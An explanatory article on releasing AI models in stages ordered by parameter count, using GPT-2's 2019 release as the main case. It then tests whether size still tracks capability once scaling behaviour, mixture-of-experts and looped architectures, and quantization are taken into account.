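# Parameter count as a measure of capability in staged releases of AI models

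## How GPT-2 was released in stages by size

Staged release is the practice of releasing an AI system in steps, with time between them to gather evidence for the next decision. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI built in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and released from smallest to largest between February and November 2019. OpenAI ordered the releases by parameter count because its larger models wrote more convincing text, which it feared people might misuse.

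### Parameters, weights and open release

A language model predicts which token comes next in a passage. Tokens are units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program can generate text of any length by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities and adding it to the passage. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, reports that the model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can use up to the last 1,024 tokens of a passage.

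Between the passage and the probabilities lies a long chain of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and all of them together are the model's weights. They start out more or less random. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that really came next, and nudges the parameters so that the right token becomes a little more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens it is the average

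loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it)

and lower is better. Papers from 2019 mostly quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, usually converted to a figure per word. It has a handier reading: a model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, narrower set of text. It takes far less compute than pretraining and can greatly change a model's style or subject. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must predict the final word of a passage. People can guess that word only if they have at least 50 tokens of context.

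Anyone who has a model's weights and a little code can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let others send text in and get text back, which allows it to monitor use, refuse some requests and block users who abuse the service. Or it can publish the weights, making the system an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. At four bytes per parameter, the largest GPT-2 takes up about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The developer can later remove the file from its website, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded or control how they fine-tune them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release methods into six levels of access and notes that downloadable models are hard to track for misuse and that users can more easily weaken or disable their safety controls.

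The order in which a developer publishes model weights matters because publication cannot be undone. A developer can define the stages by who gets access, as Stability AI tried to do in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. It first offered the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked after 12 days. OpenAI defined its stages mainly by which model it published. If the smallest model is the least dangerous, publishing it first means that the first irreversible step is the one that can do the least harm.

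### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which it found by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. The announcement showed samples that stayed coherent for a page or more, which OpenAI had selected from the model's attempts. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself, changed topic abruptly or wrote about fires burning under water.

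OpenAI expected GPT-2 to have good uses, such as writing aids, translation and better speech recognition. But it also warned that people could use such a system to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI was worried about scale, because text generators lower the cost of a disinformation campaign. It had demonstrated this in a small way with a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

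OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper, the smallest of the four models and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure that it was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to talk. OpenAI set out no schedule for further releases in the original post, but promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months.

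In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model and began to use the term "staged release" for "the gradual release of a family of models over time". It also released machine-written text for researchers who wanted to study or detect it, with around 250,000 samples per model and setting. The samples came from all four model sizes, including the two that were still unreleased. OpenAI also published a portion of the training data and a first analysis of how detectable the output was.

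The 774-million-parameter model followed on August 20, with a technical report on the release and a template legal agreement for organisations to share unreleased models for non-commercial use. On November 5 OpenAI released the last and largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a detector it had trained to recognise GPT-2's output.

Sources give two sets of parameter counts for the GPT-2 models. The paper and the early posts list 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million. OpenAI later said these counts were wrong and corrected them to 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million. The correction did not change the order of the models by size.

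OpenAI staged the release by size because performance tended to improve as models grew. Radford and colleagues found that scores across tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, so each doubling brought a similar gain. OpenAI expected the risk of misuse to grow with size too. In May it judged that risk to be higher for the medium model than for the small one, but substantially lower than for the largest. It also thought that many others could already train a model as capable as the medium one, so there was less reason to withhold it. Its considerations included how easily various users could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others might replicate and publish the larger models, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and what it could learn about actual use.

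The delay between stages was meant to give people time to examine each model, weigh risks and benefits, and prepare, and to let experience with the smaller models inform the decision on the larger ones. In August, OpenAI said that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. Staging of this kind is a conditional commitment, and experience with a small model can inform it only if what people learn carries over to a bigger one.

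### Partners, monitoring and replications

Starting in May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security while the public had only the smaller ones. By August it had arrangements with four research institutions. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use the model. A group at the University of Oregon built tests for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin examined whether fine-tuning makes the output harder to detect.

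The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and obtained synthetic propaganda for each position. At Cornell, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. This result made OpenAI more cautious in August. A later Cornell survey found so little difference in credibility between the two largest models that OpenAI became more willing to release the largest one.

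OpenAI also monitored public online forums for signs of misuse of the released models. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which depend on sending many messages, few of which succeed. It had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases.

OpenAI's monitoring suggests that crude, visible misuse had not taken off, but it offered little evidence about discreet misuse or about the largest model. Watching forums catches people who discuss their plans in the open, and they are likely to be less skilled and less well funded. An intelligence service or an organised fraud ring would leave little trace there. OpenAI also could not see how people used the models they had downloaded. Convincing fake reviews are hard to tell from real ones, and OpenAI considered its own detector too inaccurate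 to rely on alone. The 774-million-parameter model had been public for only eleven weeks when OpenAI decided to release the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The company conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

In the same passage, OpenAI also conceded that motivated people could build such models without waiting for a release. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made one early attempt. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, published in June, he wrote that he had never worked with this kind of model before. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for around a week on hardware that Google let him use for free. He announced that he would publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but changed his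 mind after people wrote to him.

Later in August, after OpenAI's third stage, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Anyone could now download a model of that size, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, the researchers estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000 and stressed that two master's students with no background in language modelling had done the work. They had rebuilt the training data from Reddit links and adapted code from GROVER, a similar model made by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI for generating and detecting fake news. On most datasets, their model's perplexities were close to those of OpenAI's. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, which it was not, and that large models were the best available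 tool for detecting text from other large models.

Other developers followed OpenAI's lead. The makers of GROVER held back their larger versions at first, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, did the same with a chatbot it had based on GPT-2. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, justifying this by calling it "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT‑2". AI21 was using parameter count to say that models from three different developers were equally safe to publish, whereas OpenAI had used it only to rank four versions of the same model.

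By August, the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, and OpenAI acknowledged that by November other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its plan, to give the field one complete example of a staged release. By then, the last stage probably added little to what people could already do. A delay also loses its effect as training gets cheaper. In *GPT-2 five years later*, the programmer Willison (2024) remarked that by June 2024 training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost around $20.

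### Why size was a reasonable ordering

Parameter count is an easily measured proxy for capability, which is hard to measure. It was a good proxy for the four GPT-2 models because Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used the same architecture, vocabulary and training text for all of them. The larger models had more layers, and each layer was wider. A model's recipe is everything besides size that shapes it (its data, its architecture, how long it is trained and any training that follows). Models of different sizes that one developer makes with largely the same recipe form a model family. Size is the main thing that varies within a family, so a difference in performance is very probably an effect of size.

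The scores bear this out. In the table a higher figure is better for the two accuracy columns and a lower one for perplexity.

| Released (2019) | Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy | Children's Book Test, common nouns | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 12 | 46.0% | 87.65% | 37.5 |
| May | 355M | 24 | 55.5% | 92.35% | 26.4 |
| August | 774M | 36 | 60.1% | 93.45% | 22.1 |
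| November | 1,558M | 48 | 63.2% | 93.30% | 17.5 |

A larger model scored lower than a smaller one on only one of ten published measures, and only by 0.15 of a percentage point. That measure was part of the Children's Book Test, in which the model picks a missing word out of ten candidates. The largest model answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest, which did no better than always giving the most common answer for each type of question. All four models would have improved with more training, so none had reached the limit of what its size allowed.

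The models differed mainly in size, but the researchers also tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters, separately for each one. Training a larger model takes more operations per token, so training compute (the total number of operations) rises with size unless the developer trains it on less text. Ordering the models in a family like this one by compute would probably have produced the same four stages.

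Ordering models by size failed for a model from outside OpenAI's family. Leahy's replication was the same size as OpenAI's largest model and followed the published description as closely as he could. But he did not know every training setting, he had collected his own data, and he had to use a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, because the usual one did not fit into memory. His *Addendum*, written after OpenAI had helped him evaluate the model, reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, against 8.6 for OpenAI's version. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, it was 44 against 19, and on the Penn Treebank, a collection of older news text, 202 against 37. OpenAI's smallest model, with less than a tenth of the parameters, had scored 35, 29 and 66 on the same three tests. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as that one. Under a rule based strictly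 on parameter count, his model would not have been released until November.

That was an amateur's first try, and he thought the faults were easy to fix, so in 2019 one could still take it for an accident. Developers kept going by size after GPT-2. Reviewing the releases of 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that developers had generally been open with language models below about six billion parameters, while more powerful ones tended to stay closed. But the models people now compare come from many developers who train them in different ways, and some developers focus on getting more capability from fewer parameters. This raises the questions of whether size still ranks models by capability and, if it doesn't, what should decide which model is released first.

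## What staging by size assumes

OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2 first because its larger models performed better and it feared their misuse. It takes several more assumptions to get from there to a release plan. They come down to five premises about parameter count as a proxy:

1. Order: of two models, the one with fewer parameters is the less capable.
2. Spacing: equal steps in size bring roughly predictable steps in capability. A step here means a ratio, so going from 100 to 200 million parameters counts the same as going from 1 to 2 billion. In symbols, gain ≈ k · log₂(N₂/N₁), where N₁ and N₂ are the two parameter counts, the logarithm counts the doublings between them, and k is the gain per doubling, which someone can estimate in advance.
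3. Relevance: the capability that rises with size is the one that makes misuse easier.
4. Stability: a given parameter count indicates the same level of capability next year, and at another developer, as it does here and now.
5. Resistance to gaming: a developer can't move a model into an earlier stage by lowering its parameter count while keeping its capability.

Any other measure that might define release stages, such as training compute or a test score, must pass the same five tests.

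If the premise of order fails, the first irreversible release may be the most dangerous one. A developer relies on spacing to decide how far apart to put the stages, but a plan can work without it as long as someone measures what changes at each step. If relevance fails, the stages may be in order but have little to do with harm. OpenAI needed only order, spacing and relevance in 2019, because it was ranking its own models and had no reason to game its own rule. AI21 also needed stability when it justified releasing HAIM by its size. Gaming becomes a concern once a model's parameter count has consequences that a developer would rather avoid. Under a limit of one billion parameters, a developer could build a model just below the limit and use the savings for more training.

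### Order and spacing in GPT-2's own results

GPT-2 is a favourable test case for staging by size, because little other than size varied between the four models. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the published benchmarks, with one tiny exception. Radford and colleagues described the sizes as approximately evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but the step from 124 to 355 million parameters is 1.5 doublings, the next is 1.1 and the last is 1.0. The table therefore gives the change per doubling for two benchmarks and for two measures of how well the models' text passes for human writing.

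| Step | Doublings | LAMBADA accuracy | Loss on WikiText-103 | Credibility with readers (1–10) | Simple detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M to 355M | 1.5 | +6.3 points | −0.23 | – | +0.4 points |
| 355M to 774M | 1.1 | +4.1 points | −0.16 | +0.58 | −10.5 points |
| 774M to 1,558M | 1.0 | +3.1 points | −0.23 | +0.19 | −2.8 points |

The spacing between model sizes predicted benchmark performance fairly well. If the last doubling in size had brought as much improvement as the one before, the largest model's accuracy on LAMBADA would have been 64.3 percent, and it was 63.2 percent. The same assumption predicts a credibility rating from readers of 7.3, well above the actual 6.9.

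Credibility scores are closer than LAMBADA scores to measuring the harm OpenAI feared. They come from a survey that Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch ran in October 2019. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) later reported the survey along with two other experiments. Brundage worked at OpenAI. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger models, each continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A short script removed stray advertisements and newsletter prompts, and nobody picked out the better stories. About 200 people per model, recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings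 and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The first step gained 0.65 and the second 0.19, which is about a third as much per doubling. Each score is the sum of three ratings from 1 to 4, minus two, so a gain of 0.19 is equivalent to about one reader in five giving one of the three ratings one point higher. That gain was not statistically significant. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* compares the distributions of scores for the two largest models and gives a p-value of 0.956. This means that if readers rated the two models' stories the same way, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 96 times in 100.

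Kreps and McCain expected that a bigger sample would make the difference statistically significant. They had also surveyed readers for one model after another, without assigning readers to models at random, and had used a single news event. The data therefore show that the last doubling had a small effect on the average reader of such a story, but can't show that it had none. OpenAI learned this by measuring, since the parameter counts alone would have suggested two steps of nearly equal size.

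The average may also hide differences between the models' best stories. Nineteen readers gave the largest model top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the release, that the larger model's advantage was more in its best stories than in its average. A difference of five readers out of 200 is weak evidence for that, but the best stories matter if a propagandist can discard the failures.

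In an earlier experiment, over the summer of 2019, Kreps and McCain discarded generated stories that had obvious errors of grammar or fact or wandered off the subject, and kept the most readable three or four of every 20. About 66 percent of readers found the chosen stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models the figure was around 75 percent, statistically similar to that for the real article. One story from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article and every story from the largest model, and an earlier version of OpenAI's report said that the 774-million-parameter model sometimes did better. In November, OpenAI added a footnote saying that such reversals happen occasionally but that the 1.5-billion-parameter model is generally superior. Picking only the best few outputs had masked the differences between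 the ordinary ones. A larger model can therefore write more credible text on average even if a particular text from a smaller model is more credible than one of its own.

In the survey, accuracy varied more from one model size to the next than believability or clarity did. But believability mattered more to readers, who often noticed a mistake and explained it away. So part of the larger models' gain was in accuracy, which these readers didn't much care about. Credibility is also only a proxy for harm. Kreps, McCain and Brundage found that reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy.

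OpenAI also tested how easily software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Clark, Radford and Wu trained a simple detector based on the words and word pairs in a text, and tested it on an even mix of human and machine writing, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right 88.3 percent of the time for the smallest model, 88.9 for the next, 77.2 for the third and 74.3 for the largest. Accuracy rose slightly between the two smallest models, and nearly all of the decline came between 355 and 774 million parameters. The larger gain in credibility came at the same step, although nothing about the parameter counts sets that step apart from the others.

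These detection rates are for text in which the program draws each token from the model's full list of probabilities. People who want cleaner text often let it choose only among the 40 likeliest tokens. This leaves a statistical trace, such as too few names and too many pronouns, and the detector did much better on such text, with rates of 96.8, 95.2, 94.4 and 92.7 percent from the smallest model to the largest. Detection now falls with each increase in size, but only by about four points in total. For the largest model, changing the sampling method moved detection by 18 points, more than the full range of model sizes did under either method. The largest model with the restricted setting was detected more often than the smallest model without it.

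Clark and colleagues also ran the detector on text from a version of the largest model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The detector's accuracy on the restricted setting fell from 92.7 to 70.2 percent, though about half of the drop came from the reviews being shorter. Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it or change the sampling method without changing its parameter count.

The later, better detector, which recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's text, revealed another problem with staging. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on larger models' output worked well on text from smaller models, but training on smaller models' output made it worse at detecting text from larger ones. Staging by size therefore gives defenders the less useful models first. The sample texts OpenAI published in May partly solved this problem because they came from all four models.

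### Order within a family and across families

The GPT-2 results concern a single model family. There is a mathematical reason to expect order to hold inside a family and to be much less reliable outside it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula for how pretraining loss depends on size and data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from a set of training runs. If every model is trained on the same text, only the middle term differs between them, and it shrinks as N grows, so the larger model has the lower loss.

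If the developer can also vary the amount of text, a smaller model comes out ahead when

A · (1/N_small^α − 1/N_large^α) < B · (1/D_large^β − 1/D_small^β)

To overtake a larger model, a smaller one needs enough extra training text to lower its loss by more than its missing parameters raise it. However much text it is trained on, its loss can't fall below E + A/N_small^α, so it can't overtake a large enough and well enough trained model from the same recipe. But the constants differ between recipes. Another developer with cleaner data or a different architecture has its own constants, as does the same developer two years later, and the formula doesn't limit how far one recipe's small models can overtake another's large ones.

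Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested recent model families on mathematics problems and expert-level questions, giving the models varying amounts of help. Larger models still generally scored above smaller ones in the same family at every level of help.

Even within a family, whether larger models perform better depends on how carefully the developer trains each one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. When they used only 4 or 16 combinations for each size, they could not see the relationship between size and loss. With 64 it became visible, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. About 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at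 134 million. OpenAI tuned each GPT-2 model separately, which probably helped the four models' performance follow their size so closely. Leahy's weak copy shows how much performance can suffer when someone else trains the model.

"Smaller means less capable" is a good rule within a model family, and the explanation is known. When models come from different developers or years, their relative capability depends on how they were trained as much as on their size, so results from a single family, such as GPT-2, can't support the rule there.

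### Predicting a larger model from its smaller siblings

In a staged release, the developer wants to learn from the smaller models before it releases the larger ones, so it needs more from parameter count than a correct ranking by capability. OpenAI had trained all four GPT-2 models before it published any, so it could run benchmarks on the largest. Outsiders without a partnership agreement had to predict the largest model's scores from the models already released. OpenAI, too, had to guess how people would misuse the largest model from what they did with the smaller ones. A developer that plans its stages before it has finished training also has to predict the benchmark scores.

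Researchers have found it difficult to predict a model's test scores from its scale, even on ordinary tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied the problem using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability a model gives to the right answer among everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When they counted only the probabilities of the listed options, as the benchmark does, that share fell to about 40 percent. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

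Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from model size because they depend on how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, as well as that of the right answer. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1 percent and every wrong option less than that, while a larger model in the same family gives the right answer 5 percent and one wrong option 6 percent. The larger model is five times as likely to produce the right answer, but only the smaller model is marked correct.

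Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted scores against pretraining loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores improve in a regular way. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. As loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend. A sudden jump violates only the premise about spacing, since the model with lower loss still scores higher, but scores that get worse also violate the premise about order.

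Some of this irregularity comes from the way researchers test. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, produced an up-and-down curve in one project and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices. On another task, the trend disappeared because the models' losses were too similar for it to be visible. The 39 percent therefore reflects the methods used in a small number of projects, and better methods could raise it.

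A team at Apple got much better results by keeping the recipe fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. For models that all saw 20 tokens of text per parameter, they found that accuracy on twelve benchmarks followed a simple law:

−log Q = A/C^α

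Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The constants were estimated from the runs with less compute and used to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

This conflicts less with the work of Schaeffer and colleagues than it seems to. They measured correlations for single questions, and a benchmark average smooths out much of the noise in those. The Apple predictions also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7 in compute. At a fixed ratio of text to parameters, compute grows with the square of size, so this is about 2.6 times the parameters, or slightly less than the step from GPT-2's smallest model to the next. And when Krajewski and colleagues estimated the constants, they left out runs that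 scored less than five points above chance.

That last restriction matters because the hardest case for a staged release is a small model that scores zero on a task, since the next size up could then get almost any score. Van Adrichem and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They fitted an ordinary curve to the two smallest models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and extended it to the 32-billion-parameter model. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100 percent, but the model scored 12 percent.

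To fix this, the researchers make the test easier in small steps. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words blanked out, and vary how much they reveal. Small models that fail the original problem begin to succeed with help, and more help has much the same effect as more parameters. The researchers fit a single formula to size and help together, then use it to predict how a large model would score with no help. A prediction from the same two Qwen2.5 models came within 3 points of the true score. Across the families and benchmarks they tested, the method lowered the typical error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

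Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which dangerous capabilities appear, but they have not tried the method on safety tests. The method needs a correct worked solution for every problem, which is itself sensitive when the task is dangerous. Until someone shows that the method works on such tasks, a small model's failure on one is weak evidence that the next model in the family will fail too.

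One could object that pretraining loss is far more regular than task scores. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that the loss of well-tuned models follows a regular law down to 4 million parameters, although extrapolating it to much larger models compounds small errors. They also rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size. If that is right, loss ranks the models in a family and measures the gaps between them more reliably than any single benchmark does.

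But a developer can infer what a model can do from its predicted loss only if someone has already tested a model with that loss, and nobody has done so for the largest model in a family. Forecasting task performance from the loss brings back the old difficulty, and Krajewski and colleagues found that going through an intermediate measure of this kind added errors. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares ways of predicting a model's later scores from its early training, a related problem with size held constant. Its forecasts on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, were off by 9.4 percentage points when based on loss and by 0.3 when based on a measure built from expert solutions to the task. However, loss did slightly better than that measure on one of the other tasks, and compute did slightly better on another.

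Loss is also much less meaningful for comparing models trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code.

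## What a parameter count counts

The premises so far treat a model's size as a single number, which was reasonable for GPT-2. Each of the four GPT-2 models used practically all of its parameters once for every token and stored them all at the same precision, so the parameter count determined how much memory the model needed and how much arithmetic it did per token. This is not true of many current models, and developers often publish two or three different counts for one model.

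A year before GPT-2, Merity, Keskar and Socher wrote in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) that parameter count is a "poor proxy for the complexity and hardware requirements" of a model. They worked with recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. On the same type of graphics chip, their network with 151 million parameters processed about 120 million tokens of training text an hour, while one with 47 million parameters processed about 96 million. (The tokens were words for the larger network and single characters for the smaller one.) The larger network used a layer that can process many tokens at once, while the smaller one had to finish each token before starting the next. They made exceptions for devices with very little memory and for models so large that their size alone demands substantial resources.

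### Total and active parameters

GPT-2 is a dense model, so every token passes through the whole model. The program first looks up a list of numbers that represents the token. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which holds most of the layer's parameters, transforms the result. After the last layer, the model compares the list with every entry in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a dense model with N parameters does roughly 2N operations per token.

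A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in most layers with many smaller ones, the experts, and uses only a few of them at a time:

1. A small router gives each expert a score for the current token.
2. The model picks the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher scores.

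The next layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to different experts. A model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores. Its active parameters are those it uses to process a single token, which include the ones in the attention steps, the routers and the chosen experts. The active count determines most of the arithmetic per token, but the hardware needs fast access to all the parameters because nobody knows in advance which experts the next token will use.

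The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a large mixture-of-experts model, in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion, or 4.2 percent, are active for each token. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, 64 of its 66 layers each have 256 experts, from which a router picks six for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token.

Total and active parameter counts can rank the same models differently. Raschka gives 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5.2, and 1 trillion total and 32 billion active for Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models from China. Kimi K2.5 has more total parameters than GLM-5.2 but fewer active ones.

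### Looped models

A looped model sends each token through some of its layers more than once, so computation grows while the parameter count stays the same. Thinking Machines released one, Inkling 2 Mini, on November 20, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, describes its 24 layers as four blocks of six. The first and last blocks run once and the middle two run three times, so each token goes through 48 layer steps. A model can carry out only a limited number of dependent reasoning steps before it produces a token, and the extra passes let it build on its own intermediate results.

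Looping, in which a model reuses some of its parameters in extra passes, makes even the active count ambiguous. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives 26.4 billion total parameters, 3.4 billion active ones, and 5.4 billion "weight activations", which count a parameter again each time it is reused. According to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), each of the two extra passes adds about a billion weight activations. But Thinking Machines' comparison table lists 5.4 billion as the activated figure. Ollama's download page, *inkling-2-mini*, also lists 5.4 billion active parameters, while Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives 3 billion.

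The larger figure is the better guide to speed, because the hardware has to read the looped layers from memory on every pass. At 16 bits per parameter, 5.4 billion parameter reads add up to 10.8 gigabytes per token. Memory that delivers 614 gigabytes a second, the speed Thinking Machines assumes in its comparisons, allows at most 57 tokens a second. Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model from Alibaba with almost the same total size, has to read 54 gigabytes per token and can't exceed 11 tokens a second.

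Thinking Machines also released a research version in which the user chooses the number of passes. Without writing out its reasoning, this model could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds when it made one pass and 37 seconds when it made three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training. More passes did not help it recall facts, because factual knowledge depends mostly on total parameters. The company also trained a version without loops, which cost 7.5 percent less to train. Constantin reports that this version needed 140 percent more computation in use to perform as well.

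Mini's total parameter count is partly a result of pruning. During training, Thinking Machines removed two-thirds of the experts and then trained the rest on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model. It did this so the model would fit on a laptop, but a developer could use the same method to stay under a size limit. This weakens the premise that total parameter count is hard to game. Active parameter count is no harder to game, because a developer can lower it by sending each token to fewer experts.

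### Bits per parameter

A parameter count also leaves out how precisely the model stores each parameter. Quantization means storing parameters in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program divides the parameters into small groups, stores a common scale for each group, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 levels on that scale. The rounding costs some accuracy, usually more as the number of bits falls. The memory for the parameters alone is

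gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

The table applies this to Inkling 2 Mini and lists the results next to the requirements in Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a guide to running compressed versions of the model.

| Bits per parameter | Calculated memory | Memory according to Unsloth |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.8 GB | – |
| 8 | 26.4 GB | 24 GB |
| 4 | 13.2 GB | 17–18 GB |
| 2 | 6.6 GB | 10–11 GB |
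| 1 | 3.3 GB | 9 GB |

A "4-bit" file takes up more than 4 bits per parameter because it has to store the scales and usually keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Thinking Machines trained most of Mini's parameters in a 4-bit format from the start and the last four layers in an 8-bit one. The official version takes up about 20 gigabytes, or 6 bits per parameter. Mini has 17 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, but its file is only about three times as large.

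A model with more parameters can have a smaller file. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) used an 8-bit model with 1.9 billion parameters that took up 2.7 gigabytes and a 4-bit model with 3.7 billion parameters that took up 2.2 gigabytes. Users can also quantize a downloaded model further so that more people can run it.

### More computation from the same weights

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so it can use more computation on a problem by writing more tokens. It reads the intermediate steps it has already written as it produces the next one, which lets it solve problems in stages, detect mistakes and start again. Some developers let the user set how much of this intermediate work a model does. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes such a setting for a model with 276 billion total and 12 billion active parameters.

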